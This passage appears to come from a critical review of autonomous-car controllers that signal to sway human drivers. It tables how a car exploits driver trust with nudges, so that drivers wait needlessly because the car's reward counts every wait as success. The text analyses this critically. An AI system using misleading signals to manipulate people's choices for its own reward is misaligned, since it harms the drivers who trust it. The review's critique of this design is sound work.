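When drivers are more trusting, the car can do more than announce its intentions. It always nudges before going, and also nudges before some stops, as often as it can while still persuading the driver to wait. The last column of the table below is calculated from the payoffs.

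| Driver's trust θ | Share of stops with a nudge | Meetings in which the driver waits | Driver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 22% | 38% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 38% | 50% | 0.20 |

The more drivers trust the car, the more often they wait for a car that was going to stop anyway. At full trust, they do no better than without any signal. This happens because the car's reward counts every wait as a success, even when there was no danger. The policy is public, as Peng and colleagues intended, but drivers would do better with a car that nudged only when it was about to go. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019) had already studied robots that use people's trust to influence them, rather than only trying to increase it.

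In a simulated hour of traffic with θ at 0.6, drivers waited in 38 percent of meetings and there were no crashes. A car that wrongly assumed full trust made its nudges too short to persuade anyone, went ahead as if they had worked, and crashed in about 20 percent of meetings.

A much smaller error would also be enough, because the car raises the driver's belief to exactly 40 percent, which leaves no margin. If the car used a θ of 0.6 and the true value was 0.55, the belief would reach only about 38 percent, and every nudge would fail. Peng and colleagues assumed that the car has the correct θ and that θ never changes, and they tested no human drivers. Their θ measures how much people rely on a signal, so BAIT's trust ratings can't supply its value.

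### Exploiting the car or just driving on

Mun and colleagues say that people "exploit" predictably defensive robots, as when drivers won't let a hesitant vehicle merge or pedestrians assert their right of way. But a pedestrian who has the right of way is entitled to use it. "Exploit" better describes the bridge game, where participants took the turn that the rules gave to the car.

Who should give way in a merge depends on the road. In Illinois, where four of BAIT's seven designers work, the General Assembly's *Driving on roadways laned for traffic* forbids drivers to leave their lane until they have made sure the move is safe. At intersections with merging lanes, the state's *Merging traffic* requires drivers on both roads to adjust their speed and position to avoid a collision. The Queensland Government tells drivers whose marked lane is ending to give way to traffic in the lane they are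 entering, but on roads without lane markings, the vehicle ahead has priority.

BAIT's car started ahead, so it would have had priority under the rule for unmarked roads. But it was changing lanes on a two-lane road, where the car that moves over normally has to yield. A participant who kept their speed was probably within their rights. Speeding up to shut the car out would be harder to defend, but the study measured how far participants advanced, and both choices raise that figure.

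People may also refuse to yield because they are anxious, not just to take advantage of the car. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (Ma and Zhang, 2022) reports an online experiment with 36 drivers, in which aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious around automated cars than around human-driven ones and were more likely to act aggressively toward them. If anxiety makes people refuse to yield, a car that deliberately keeps them unsure of what it will do could make them even less likely to yield.

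Some people took advantage of cooperative machines in earlier experiments, but *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that this behavior does not hold across cultures. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly but not when acting selfishly or altruistically*, people cooperated with fair agents about as much as with other people, but less with agents that were selfish or always cooperative. Those participants exchanged messages and met a new partner in every round, so the result may not carry over to commuters and cars. Still, it suggests trying a car that takes turns with others, which none of the three BAIT controllers was designed to do.

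BAIT's formulas don't distinguish a driver who is exploiting the car from one with a good reason to keep going. Someone late for a hospital appointment and someone who enjoys blocking robots would both lower the car's success rate and trigger the influence mode. Neither of BAIT's cost functions includes what the driver loses by yielding, which the 2018 courtesy term did include.
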